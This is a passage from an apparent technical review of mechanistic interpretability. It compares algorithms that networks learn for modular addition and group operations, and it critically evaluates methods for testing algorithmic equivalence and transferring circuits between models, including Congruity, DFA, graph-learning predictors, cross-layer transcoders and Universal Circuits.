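Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two methods apart. One measure ranges from 0, if the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, to 1, if the difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle in the first network, the pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When they varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply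 from one method to the other, and some seemed to use both at once. All the networks compared had perfect accuracy on test sums, so networks that behave the same can use different algorithms.

The comparison left out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles clean enough to meet the criterion. The criterion was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had rough circles. Some had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

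### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. Another is $S_5$, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Its rule is to carry out one rearrangement after another, and the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock to all finite groups. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. They proposed that a network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

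$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\bigr)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The score is highest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice that of the clock.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on seven groups, training an MLP and a transformer on each with four random seeds per combination. All the networks seemed to use the method, but with different representations. Fifty MLPs trained on $S_5$ with different seeds varied in which representations they learned and how many. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs. The researchers concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which every network draws on the same family of circuits, but not in the strong form, in which they all learn the same circuits.

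*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the MLP experiment on $S_5$ and the larger group $S_6$ and came to a different conclusion. It found that the neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. The simplest example is sorting by parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. A neuron can add 1 if the left input is even and −1 if it is odd, and do the reverse for the right input. The total is zero exactly when both inputs have the same parity, and so their combination is even. Other neurons test in a similar way whether the combination puts a certain object in a certain position. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and position, the network can identify any rearrangement of five objects.

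Apart from parity, Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices. They also showed that much of the earlier evidence fits both matrix multiplication and coset counting. The formula based on matrices correlates with the number of cosets that the candidate answer shares with the right one, so a network that counts shared cosets produces scores that look as if they came from multiplying matrices.

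Some of their own interventions don't separate the two explanations either. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons, and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. They had predicted this from cosets, but matrix multiplication predicts the same result, because two minus signs cancel and a single one turns the highest score into the lowest. Replacing ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with the absolute value was a better test. The networks' prediction error fell even further, which makes sense if neurons detect whether a total is zero, but the matrix explanation doesn't predict it.

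Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both studies missed part of the structure. In their account, the representation matrices permute a small set of learned vectors. For $S_5$, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices permute just as the group permutes five objects. This accounts for both the traces of matrices in the weights and the neurons that take only a few distinct values.

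They tested each explanation with a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program has to run faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. With their explanation, it was three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the $S_5$ networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the method of proof too loose.

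### The verdict depends on the level of description

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows a sum to be split into smaller ones. For example, 10 + 3 on the clock face can be found from remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Division by 3 gives 1 + 0 = 1, and division by 4 gives 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 1. The answer is 1, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases. A wave of frequency 4 on the clock face repeats every three numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds to the remainder after division by 3.

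The theorem can't split a sum when $p$ is prime, as 59 is. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks then use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Each neuron narrows the answer to one such set, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the sets. They prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. In MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, they could usually replace the neurons with idealised waves without losing accuracy. When they used 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

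In this account, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, just as two programs are if they follow the same steps but store their data differently. The shared template is easy to satisfy, however, because it requires only wave-shaped neurons at several frequencies with suitable timing. It does not specify how the network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ.

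In a follow-up study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined this step directly. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks, and analyzed the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed the filled disc produced by adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the outputs still differed greatly between the two downloaded networks, so sharing a disc in the first layer doesn't make their full computations identical.

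They also trained an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions:

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb)$$

The disc contains only the two sums, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of structure, because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. But no map can recover the torus from the disc, because 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 are the same point on the disc. A probe that reads the first number would work on the torus and fail on the disc, even though both networks add correctly and supposedly share an abstract algorithm.

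| What is compared | Result |
|---|---|
| The frequencies or representations in use | They vary with the random seed |
| The shape of the neurons' inputs | A disc in three designs and a torus in the fourth |
| How much the output depends on the difference between the inputs | Strongly in Zhong and colleagues' pizza, weakly in their clock |
| The abstract algorithm | The same in every design that McCracken and colleagues tested |

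Which row matters depends on what a researcher wants to carry over from one network to another. A list of neurons to switch off requires agreement in the first row, and a probe requires it in the second. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires agreement in the third, because the pizza algorithm fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. If the networks agree only in the last row, the researcher can carry over only a general explanation of how they work.

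### Testing for a shared algorithm without describing it

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two networks' algorithms without first working out what those algorithms are. In the paper, an interpretation is an algorithmic description of a network, and an implementation is any network that the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

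Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples.

1. Take two models, A and B, and make two variants of each by changing components outside the circuit for the task. These components shouldn't affect how the model does the task, so the variants count as implementations of the same interpretation.
2. Measure the distance between variants by how badly a linear map predicts the hidden activations of one from those of the other.
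3. Check whether a variant of A is at least as close to A's other variant as to a variant of B. If so, add 1 to the total $s$. Do the same starting from a variant of B.
4. Repeat all this $n$ times and compute

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two models share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its sibling only about half the time, so $s/n$ and congruity should both be about 1. If siblings are always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. Ten repetitions give 20 comparisons, so congruity would be 0.9 if the sibling were closer in 11 of them and 0.1 if it were closer in 19.

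Because the formula adds the two directions together, it can give perfect congruity to two sets that are easy to tell apart. Suppose A's variants are nearly identical and B's are scattered widely around them. A's variants are then always closest to each other, but B's variants can all be closer to A's than to each other. The total is again $s/n = 1$. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference.

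Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and turned each into a transformer by setting the weights by hand. They then generated 100 networks from each transformer, with different designs and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so behaviour alone could hardly distinguish them.

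Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can therefore distinguish algorithms that produce the same answers, and it gives intermediate scores to those that are broadly similar. Hand-written networks are probably easier to compare than trained ones, which may mix several algorithms, as some of Zhong and colleagues' networks did.

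Sun and Toneva then applied the method to indirect-object identification, the task of naming the right person, in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They made ten variants of each model and compared them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. They suggest that researchers could interpret a small model and apply that interpretation to a larger model that is highly congruent with it.

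This would save only part of the work. To make the variants, they had to know which components were outside each model's circuit, which they learned from circuits that Merullo and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues had already found. Someone with a new model would have to find its circuit first, but would not have to explain it.

The low score between families is also hard to attribute to a difference in algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia have different tokenizers and training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they solved the task in the same way. Earlier studies had found heads with many of the same roles in both families, and the best-documented difference is which name the copy suppression heads suppress. In another of Sun and Toneva's experiments, GPT-2 predicting the next token had a congruity of 0.48 with GPT-2 labelling parts of speech, so two different tasks in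 one model scored higher than the same task in two families. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that congruity partly measures whether the activations come from related models. A useful control would compare two families known to share an algorithm, or two models from one family known to use different ones.

### When several explanations fit one network

Better experiments alone may not settle the dispute over $S_5$. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, raise the more basic problem that the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. In Sun and Toneva's summary of the result, several circuits can fit one algorithm and several algorithms can fit one circuit, whether researchers start from the circuit or from a proposed algorithm. Such explanations are called non-identifiable.

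A small invented example shows both problems. Suppose a network receives two bits and has two identical branches that each compute the answer, and the output layer averages their results. Either branch alone is a faithful circuit. Each branch also contains a unit whose value is the sum of the bits. One researcher could describe this unit as counting ones, while another could say that it adds the results of two logical tests, "at least one bit is 1" and "both bits are 1". The two descriptions give the same value for all four inputs, so no measurement of that unit can distinguish between them.

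Sun and Toneva argue that two networks can be tested for equivalence even if neither has a unique explanation, because one can compare the whole set of implementations of each interpretation. If two interpretations fit the same network, both sets contain that network, but they may differ elsewhere. The distance between two interpretations is therefore the largest gap between any implementation in one set and the nearest implementation in the other. It is zero only if the sets match, apart from differences that the chosen measure ignores.

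The reply works as a definition, but researchers must still choose how freely an interpretation may be matched to a circuit's parts and which circuit to start from. If any matching is allowed, a trivial interpretation that describes only the input and output fits every network with the right behaviour, so all of these networks count as equivalent. Congruity makes its variants by changing what lies outside one circuit, so if several circuits fit the model, the sample may depend on which one the researcher happened to find.

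Sun and Toneva also prove how far similar activations can support a claim of equivalence. With several error terms grouped together, their upper limit is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error}$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can vary. A detailed interpretation allows little variation, so similar activations guarantee that the interpretations are close. An abstract one, such as McCracken and colleagues' template, allows a great deal, and the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful. They prove a limit in the other direction as well, under which equivalent interpretations can't have very different activations if small changes in a circuit cause only small changes in its activations.

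### A theory of shared representations

These results concern what researchers can infer from two networks that are already trained. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why separately trained language models come to resemble each other. They assume that language has a hidden hierarchy, with meaning at the top and words and grammar at the bottom, and that different languages share only the upper levels.

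One test used invented languages. A sentence starts as a single symbol, and in each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two others, which produces 16 words. Two languages use the same rules in the early rounds and different ones in the later rounds, so a sentence and its translation have the same symbols in the early rounds but no words in common.

The best possible way to predict the next word in such a language is belief propagation, which has two phases. The first takes three steps to work upwards from the words seen so far, estimating the hidden symbols at successively higher levels. The second takes four steps to work back down to the next word. Doshi and colleagues assume that a network performs one step per layer and keeps earlier results that it will still need, as a residual stream can. Under this assumption, the middle layers contain the most information about the shared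 upper levels, while the first and last layers deal mostly with rules specific to one language.

Transformers with eight layers behaved much as the theory predicts. Their activations for a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. The same pattern appeared between two transformers trained separately, each on one language. When Doshi and colleagues used more layers, the pattern stretched over the greater depth but otherwise stayed the same. This offers a reason for the rule that layers at the same relative depth correspond, and fits Csordás and colleagues' view that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. But a uniform stretch doesn't explain why real models deviate from the rule in the middle.

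In theory, activations can also have similar geometry without sharing directions. In a transformer trained on two languages, the activations for translations had similar neighbours even if the training data never mixed the languages. But a probe trained to read a hidden symbol in one language failed on the other unless some of the transformer's training sentences mixed the two. The amount of training data the model needed for the probe to transfer was inversely proportional to the share of mixed sentences. Two separately trained models have no such sentences to align their directions, so even if their geometry matches, a researcher still has to fit a map before moving a probe from one to the other.

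One prediction also held in real language models. If layers keep earlier results, subtracting what a linear map can predict from the previous layer should leave mostly what the current layer has added. In most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this remainder was more similar between English text and its Polish or Romanian translation than the full activations were. The same subtraction might make layer maps more precise, since they are less accurate when neighbouring layers share so much content.

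The synthetic data make the theory easy to test but limit what it establishes about real models. In the main experiments, every sentence has the same length and the same tree, while natural sentences vary in both. A supplementary experiment with varying trees showed the same two phases. Doshi and colleagues also tuned the theory's assumption about how quickly a network discards results it no longer needs to match the transformers.

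The transformers did not always learn the same algorithm. Sentences with a fixed tree allow a shortcut that replaces the four downward steps with a simpler final update. Which method a transformer's activations fitted depended on how much data it had seen and how much of that data mixed the languages. Doshi and colleagues ran their main experiments with a mixing rate of 10%, at which the longer method consistently appeared. They expect natural language to favour the longer method too, because natural sentences don't have a fixed tree. They compared activations but did not trace which heads carry out each step, so the theory can suggest at what depth to look for a mechanism but not which components form it.

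## Carrying a whole circuit from one model to another

To compare circuits found separately, researchers have to run a full search in every model, and searches take more computation and become less reliable as models grow. Some recent methods try to avoid these separate searches by predicting one model's circuit from another's, by learning from many networks whose circuits are known, or by searching two models together.

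### Predicting a circuit from importance scores

Shao and colleagues take a task's circuit in a small source model and predict which components of a larger target model do the same task. They call the method Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA). It describes the source circuit as a list of scores $s$, one for each attention head and MLP block, which estimate how much patching that component would change the answer. A learned matrix $W$ converts them into scores for the target's components:

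$$\hat s = sW$$

$W$ has a row for each source component and a column for each target component, so the models can differ in width and depth.

Training $W$ requires some way to judge the predicted scores without knowing the right circuit. Shao and colleagues use the target model's own behaviour. They squash each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and use it to mix the component's clean and corrupted activations:

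$$m_j = \sigma(\hat s_j), \qquad \tilde A_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

They then adjust $W$ to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{mixed}}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n m_j$$

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the mixed model's predictions are from the clean ones. The second is the average of the mask $m$ over the target's $n$ components, and without it $W$ could restore everything.

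Suppose the source has two components and the target three (the numbers are invented). On indirect-object identification (IOI), the source scores are (2, 1), and at some point in training

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

1. The predicted scores are $\hat s = (2, 0, -2)$, and the sigmoid turns them into the mask (0.88, 0.50, 0.12).
2. If every component has an activation of 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the mixed activations are 8.8, 5.0 and 1.2.
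3. The clean model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.9 and "Paul" 0.1. If the mixed model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116$.
4. The average of the mask is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.166.
5. Training changes $W$ slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the steps with other prompts and tasks.

If the source scores on another task are (1, 2), the same matrix predicts (1, −1.5, −1), which ranks the third component above the second. So a single matrix can predict different circuits for different tasks.

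To test a prediction, Shao and colleagues keep the highest-ranked components intact and corrupt the rest, instead of mixing activations as before. They compute faithfulness for circuits of several sizes. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. It would be 1 if circuits of every size did the task as well as the full model.

### Results from Llama-3 1B to 3B

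The table gives the scores on six tasks. The "Direct" scores come from estimating each component's importance in the target itself. For the "Held out" scores, Shao and colleagues trained $W$ on the other five tasks.

| Task | Direct | DFA, same task | DFA, held out | Scrambled source scores | Shuffled columns of $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
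| Addition | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

An untrained random matrix scored 0.25 on every task. Scrambling the source scores at test time, or shuffling the columns of the trained matrix, removed most of the gain. The predictions therefore depend both on which source components are important and on which target components $W$ connects them to.

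A fourth control, which used no training, sent each source layer's scores to the two target layers nearest in relative depth. It also scored 0.25 on every task. Relative depth predicts fairly well which residual streams resemble each other, but here it was useless for finding a circuit. This is expected if only a few of the many heads in a layer are important, because a layer's depth doesn't identify which of its heads to choose.

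$W$ did better on average on held-out tasks than on tasks it had seen, probably because it had more training data in the held-out case. For multiple choice, it had 110 prompts when trained on the task itself and 65,170 when trained on the other tasks. Replacing $W$ with a small nonlinear network raised the average to 0.50 on seen tasks but lowered it to 0.32 on held-out ones.

### When the reference finds nothing

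The comparison with direct attribution makes DFA look better than it is. A score of 0.25 is the area under a curve that stays at 0 until the circuit contains half of the model and then rises in a straight line to 1. The random circuits and the ones that direct attribution found for subtraction probably recovered nothing until they contained more than half of the components.

On IOI and the two arithmetic tasks, direct attribution averaged 0.26 and DFA averaged 0.44 on held-out tasks. On the other three, where direct attribution worked, it averaged 0.49 and DFA again averaged 0.44. DFA's overall lead comes entirely from the tasks where direct attribution almost completely failed. Good circuits for those tasks exist in the 3B model, since DFA reached 0.82 on addition when it started from a different kind of importance score. Direct attribution largely failed to find them, so Shao and colleagues'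 term for it, "upper bound", is misleading.

They suggest that attribution works better on small models, which would make the source's scores cleaner than the target's. Their figures don't support this, since direct attribution averaged 0.31 on Llama-3 1B, 0.38 on 3B and 0.73 on 8B. The 1B model, which was the source, scored 0.25 on both addition and subtraction, so its ranking apparently recovered nothing even in the 1B model itself. Yet using its scores in the 3B model gave 0.51 and 0.49.

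This doesn't really seem to be carrying a circuit over, since the source scores had not identified a working one. The scores may contain useful information that a simple ranking misses. But $W$ may also have learned from the other tasks which target components are generally important, with the source scores making only small adjustments. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks share many components, so a ranking that changes little between tasks could do well.

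Scrambled scores can't rule out this explanation, because they are unlike $W$'s training data and would probably disrupt its output whether or not the explanation is true. A better control would feed $W$ real source scores from the wrong task. If the source's IOI scores yielded as good a subtraction circuit as its subtraction scores did, DFA would be transferring nothing specific to subtraction.

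Shao and colleagues also trained $W$ to copy the scores from direct attribution, and it averaged only 0.31 on held-out tasks. They conclude that learning from interventions works better than copying scores. But the copied scores were already poor, so a fair test would use a target where direct attribution works.

### Larger gaps and other models

The next table compares direct attribution with DFA on held-out tasks for all the Llama and Qwen pairs. The Qwen averages leave out addition.

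| Source and target | Components | Direct | DFA, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 528 and 700 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 528 and 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 700 and 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 360 and 364 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 360 and 612 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 364 and 612 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap between models grows. Relative to direct attribution, DFA did much worse on Llama-3 8B than on 3B, but this was because direct attribution scored higher on 8B. DFA's score with the 1B model as the source hardly changed. The 3B model was also a worse source for 8B than the smaller 1B model, although it was the better source with one of the two other kinds of importance score.

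The size of the gap doesn't explain the Qwen results either. The two smallest Qwen models have nearly the same number of components, yet DFA barely beat a random matrix. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen may organise its components differently or have noisier importance scores. Noise in the target's scores probably isn't the cause, because direct attribution worked well on the target model.

Merullo and colleagues had found by path patching that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium do IOI with heads in the same roles. This is the best-documented match between any two of the models tested, but DFA missed it, scoring 0.25 when IOI was held out and 0.22 when trained on it, no better than chance. Direct attribution in GPT-2 medium scored 1.42, which means that some partial circuits did the task better than the full model.

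In these experiments, the source and target models always come from the same family. The method doesn't require this, because only scores pass between the models, which can have different tokenizers and widths. Transfer from Llama to Qwen would be easy to test, though the results within Qwen give little reason to expect success.

### Learning from networks with known circuits

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) train one predictor on many networks and then apply it to new ones. They treat a transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. For each edge, the predictor takes gradients and the activations from a clean and a corrupted prompt, and estimates whether the edge belongs to the circuit.

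The predictor can also pass information between neighbouring edges, because the effect of one edge may depend on another. Suppose a unit activates only when its total input exceeds 1. Two edges that each deliver 0.6 have no effect separately, but together they deliver 1.2 and activate the unit. A method that scores each edge by itself could miss both.

Tan and colleagues trained the predictor on networks with known circuits, using a benchmark called InterpBench. For each case, a compiler turns a short program into transformer weights, and a second transformer is then trained to follow the same steps with more natural weights. They added eight new cases, tuned the predictor on 25 and tested it on 16 others. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random edge inside the circuit above a random edge outside it. The median score was 0.946, or 0.926 when edges did not exchange information.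 A method they adapted from research on graph networks and fitted separately to each case reached 0.950.

These scores leave room for many errors. If a circuit contained 10 of a model's 1,000 edges, a score of 0.95 would mean that about 50 wrong edges ranked above a typical right one. The predictor also carries over general patterns in how circuits look, rather than a particular circuit, so a good prediction doesn't show that two models work alike. Training requires known circuits, which nobody has for ordinary language models, so it is unclear how well the predictor would work outside the benchmark.

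### Transcoders

DFA and Tan and colleagues' method both treat a whole MLP block as one component, even though a block does many unrelated jobs. To compare circuits made of features, researchers need to know how one feature affects another. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't make this easy, because each SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, and the MLP block between two such points has neurons that respond nonlinearly.

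A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the block's output from its input, so its sparse features replace the block's neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP block and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP block, then

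$$f^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell} f^k$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent this with one feature instead of a separate copy in each layer, which makes circuits smaller.

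On a given prompt, the influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is the strength of $s$ multiplied by a connection weight. The weight measures how closely the directions that $s$ writes match the direction that $t$ reads, including any route through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed when they compute it. The resulting circuit therefore shows what information moves between tokens, but not why a head attended to one token rather than another, which is a large part of the mechanism in the induction circuit and IOI.

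When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

### Universal Circuits in vision models

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended cross-layer transcoders across two models, so that layers of both share some features. They called the results Universal Circuits and trained them on pairs of large vision models, with loss terms that encourage sparse features and outputs close to the originals. For each class, such as "rabbit", they pruned each model's circuit and kept the shared features that appeared in both.

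The circuits of each pair of models usually had a few hundred features in common, and these achieved 89% to 98% of the full circuit's accuracy in both models. Another few hundred shared features were in only one model's pruned circuit. Thasarathan and colleagues explain that both models represent these concepts but weight them differently, in their view. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without any training steps in the second model.

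The result goes further than a shared dictionary for one layer because it concerns features in many layers and tests whether they are enough to classify images. However, the percentages compare the common part's accuracy with the full circuit's, not the original model's. If a model were right on 90% of images and its full circuit on 60%, a common part with 95% of the circuit's accuracy would be right on only 57%. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) gives a reason to check the full circuit's accuracy against the original model's. Its transcoders worked well in the late layers of a vision transformer, but performance fell when they replaced all layers at all image positions.

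The size of the overlap between two models' circuits also needs a baseline. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits for two breeds of corgi overlap much more than circuits for a corgi and a revolver. A shared "rabbit" circuit might therefore consist mainly of features for furry animals. Comparing the rabbit circuit in one model with the circuit for a similar animal in the other could test this. The same study found that repeated searches for one class in one model give somewhat different circuits, so some of the features that appear in only one model's circuit may result from the search rather than from a difference between the models.

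### How a transcoder can skip a step

A transcoder can predict a model's activations correctly while computing them differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

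An invented model illustrates the problem. It receives three bits, for long ears, fur and a cage. Its first layer computes "rabbit" from ears and fur, and its second layer computes "pet rabbit" from "rabbit" and the cage:

$$\text{rabbit} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{ears} + \text{fur} - 1), \qquad \text{pet} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{rabbit} + \text{cage} - 1)$$

A faithful transcoder has one feature in each layer. But two features in the first layer can produce the same outputs:

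- The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{ears} + \text{fur} + \text{cage} - 2)$ writes "rabbit" to the first layer's output and "pet rabbit" to the second's.
- The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{ears} + \text{fur} - \text{cage} - 1)$ writes only "rabbit".

Both versions match the model exactly in both layers on all eight inputs. When all three bits are 1, the faithful version has two active features. If each writes a direction of length 1 and the penalty is proportional to length, its penalty is 2. The shortcut has one active feature that writes two directions. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty joins a feature's directions into one long vector, whose length here is $\sqrt2$, so the shortcut's penalty is about 1.41. On the other inputs, the two versions have equal penalties. The actual penalty levels off for strong features, which favours the shortcut even more. Training would therefore favour the circuit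 that skips the step.

This could create a false match between models of different depth. Suppose a second model has only one MLP layer and computes "pet rabbit" directly from the three bits. The shortcut feature describes both models, so a shared dictionary could assign them the same one-step circuit. Erasing "rabbit" between the layers of the first model would then destroy "pet rabbit", although the shared circuit predicts no effect. The loss term for accurate outputs in Universal Circuits can't prevent this by itself, because the shortcut's outputs are perfect.

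The evidence that this happens in real models is still preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that transcoders limited to single layers sometimes give a very different account of the same behaviour in a language model than cross-layer transcoders do. But the true circuits in that model are unknown, so the difference doesn't show which account is wrong.

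Single-layer transcoders have their own problems. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one on a model that computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. The training examples were random, except that 5% were identical, with the first three numbers set to 1 and the rest to 0. The transcoder learned a special feature for this repeated example because activating one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating three, but the model treats the example like any other. A shared dictionary trained on data with repeated examples might similarly contain features that look common to both models but that neither model uses.

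Olah suggests comparing Jacobians, tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The first output depends only on the first input in the true model, but also on the second and third when the special feature is present. Penalising this difference removed the feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate. Olah describes the results as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in models with superposition.

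Another response to the problem is to penalize each layer's direction separately, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the directions of two models in a crosscoder. In the rabbit example, both versions would then have a penalty of 2, which removes the shortcut's advantage but still doesn't favor the faithful version. Ameisen and colleagues instead rely on their perturbation tests, in which the original model's responses generally agreed with the circuits, with some deviations. For Universal Circuits, researchers would have to run these tests in both models, because a shared circuit can be right about one and wrong about the other.

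### What would count as success between model families

The methods differ in what they need and what they carry over.

| | DFA | Tan and colleagues' predictor | Universal Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed first | Importance scores in the source model | Many networks with known circuits | Activations of both models on the same images |
| What researchers train | A matrix for each pair of models | One predictor for all models | A set of transcoders for each pair of models |
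| What carries over | A score for each component | General patterns in how circuits look | Features and their connections |
| Tested on | Language models within one family | Small transformers built from programs | Pairs of vision models |

DFA needs the least information about how the models work, but training its matrix requires many runs of the target model. It therefore saves effort only if researchers reuse the matrix for many tasks. Universal Circuits give a much more detailed description. To apply them to language models from different families, researchers would have to pair up tokens from different tokenizers, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for crosscoders, and add an explanation of why attention heads attend where they do.

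Overlap between circuits would be a poor measure of whether a transfer succeeded. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.38 to 0.73 between the circuits of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, with features matched by how strongly their activity correlates. It calls these figures transfer coefficients, but they only compare finished circuits and don't test whether one predicts the effect of an intervention in another. Overlap is unreliable even within one model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in which circuits do the same task faithfully but share almost no connections.

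High faithfulness in the target is better evidence that a predicted circuit is useful, but it doesn't establish that the two models share a mechanism. DFA trains its matrix on the target's behaviour, so it could find components that are sufficient for a task even if the source solves it differently. It also produces a ranking even when no match exists.

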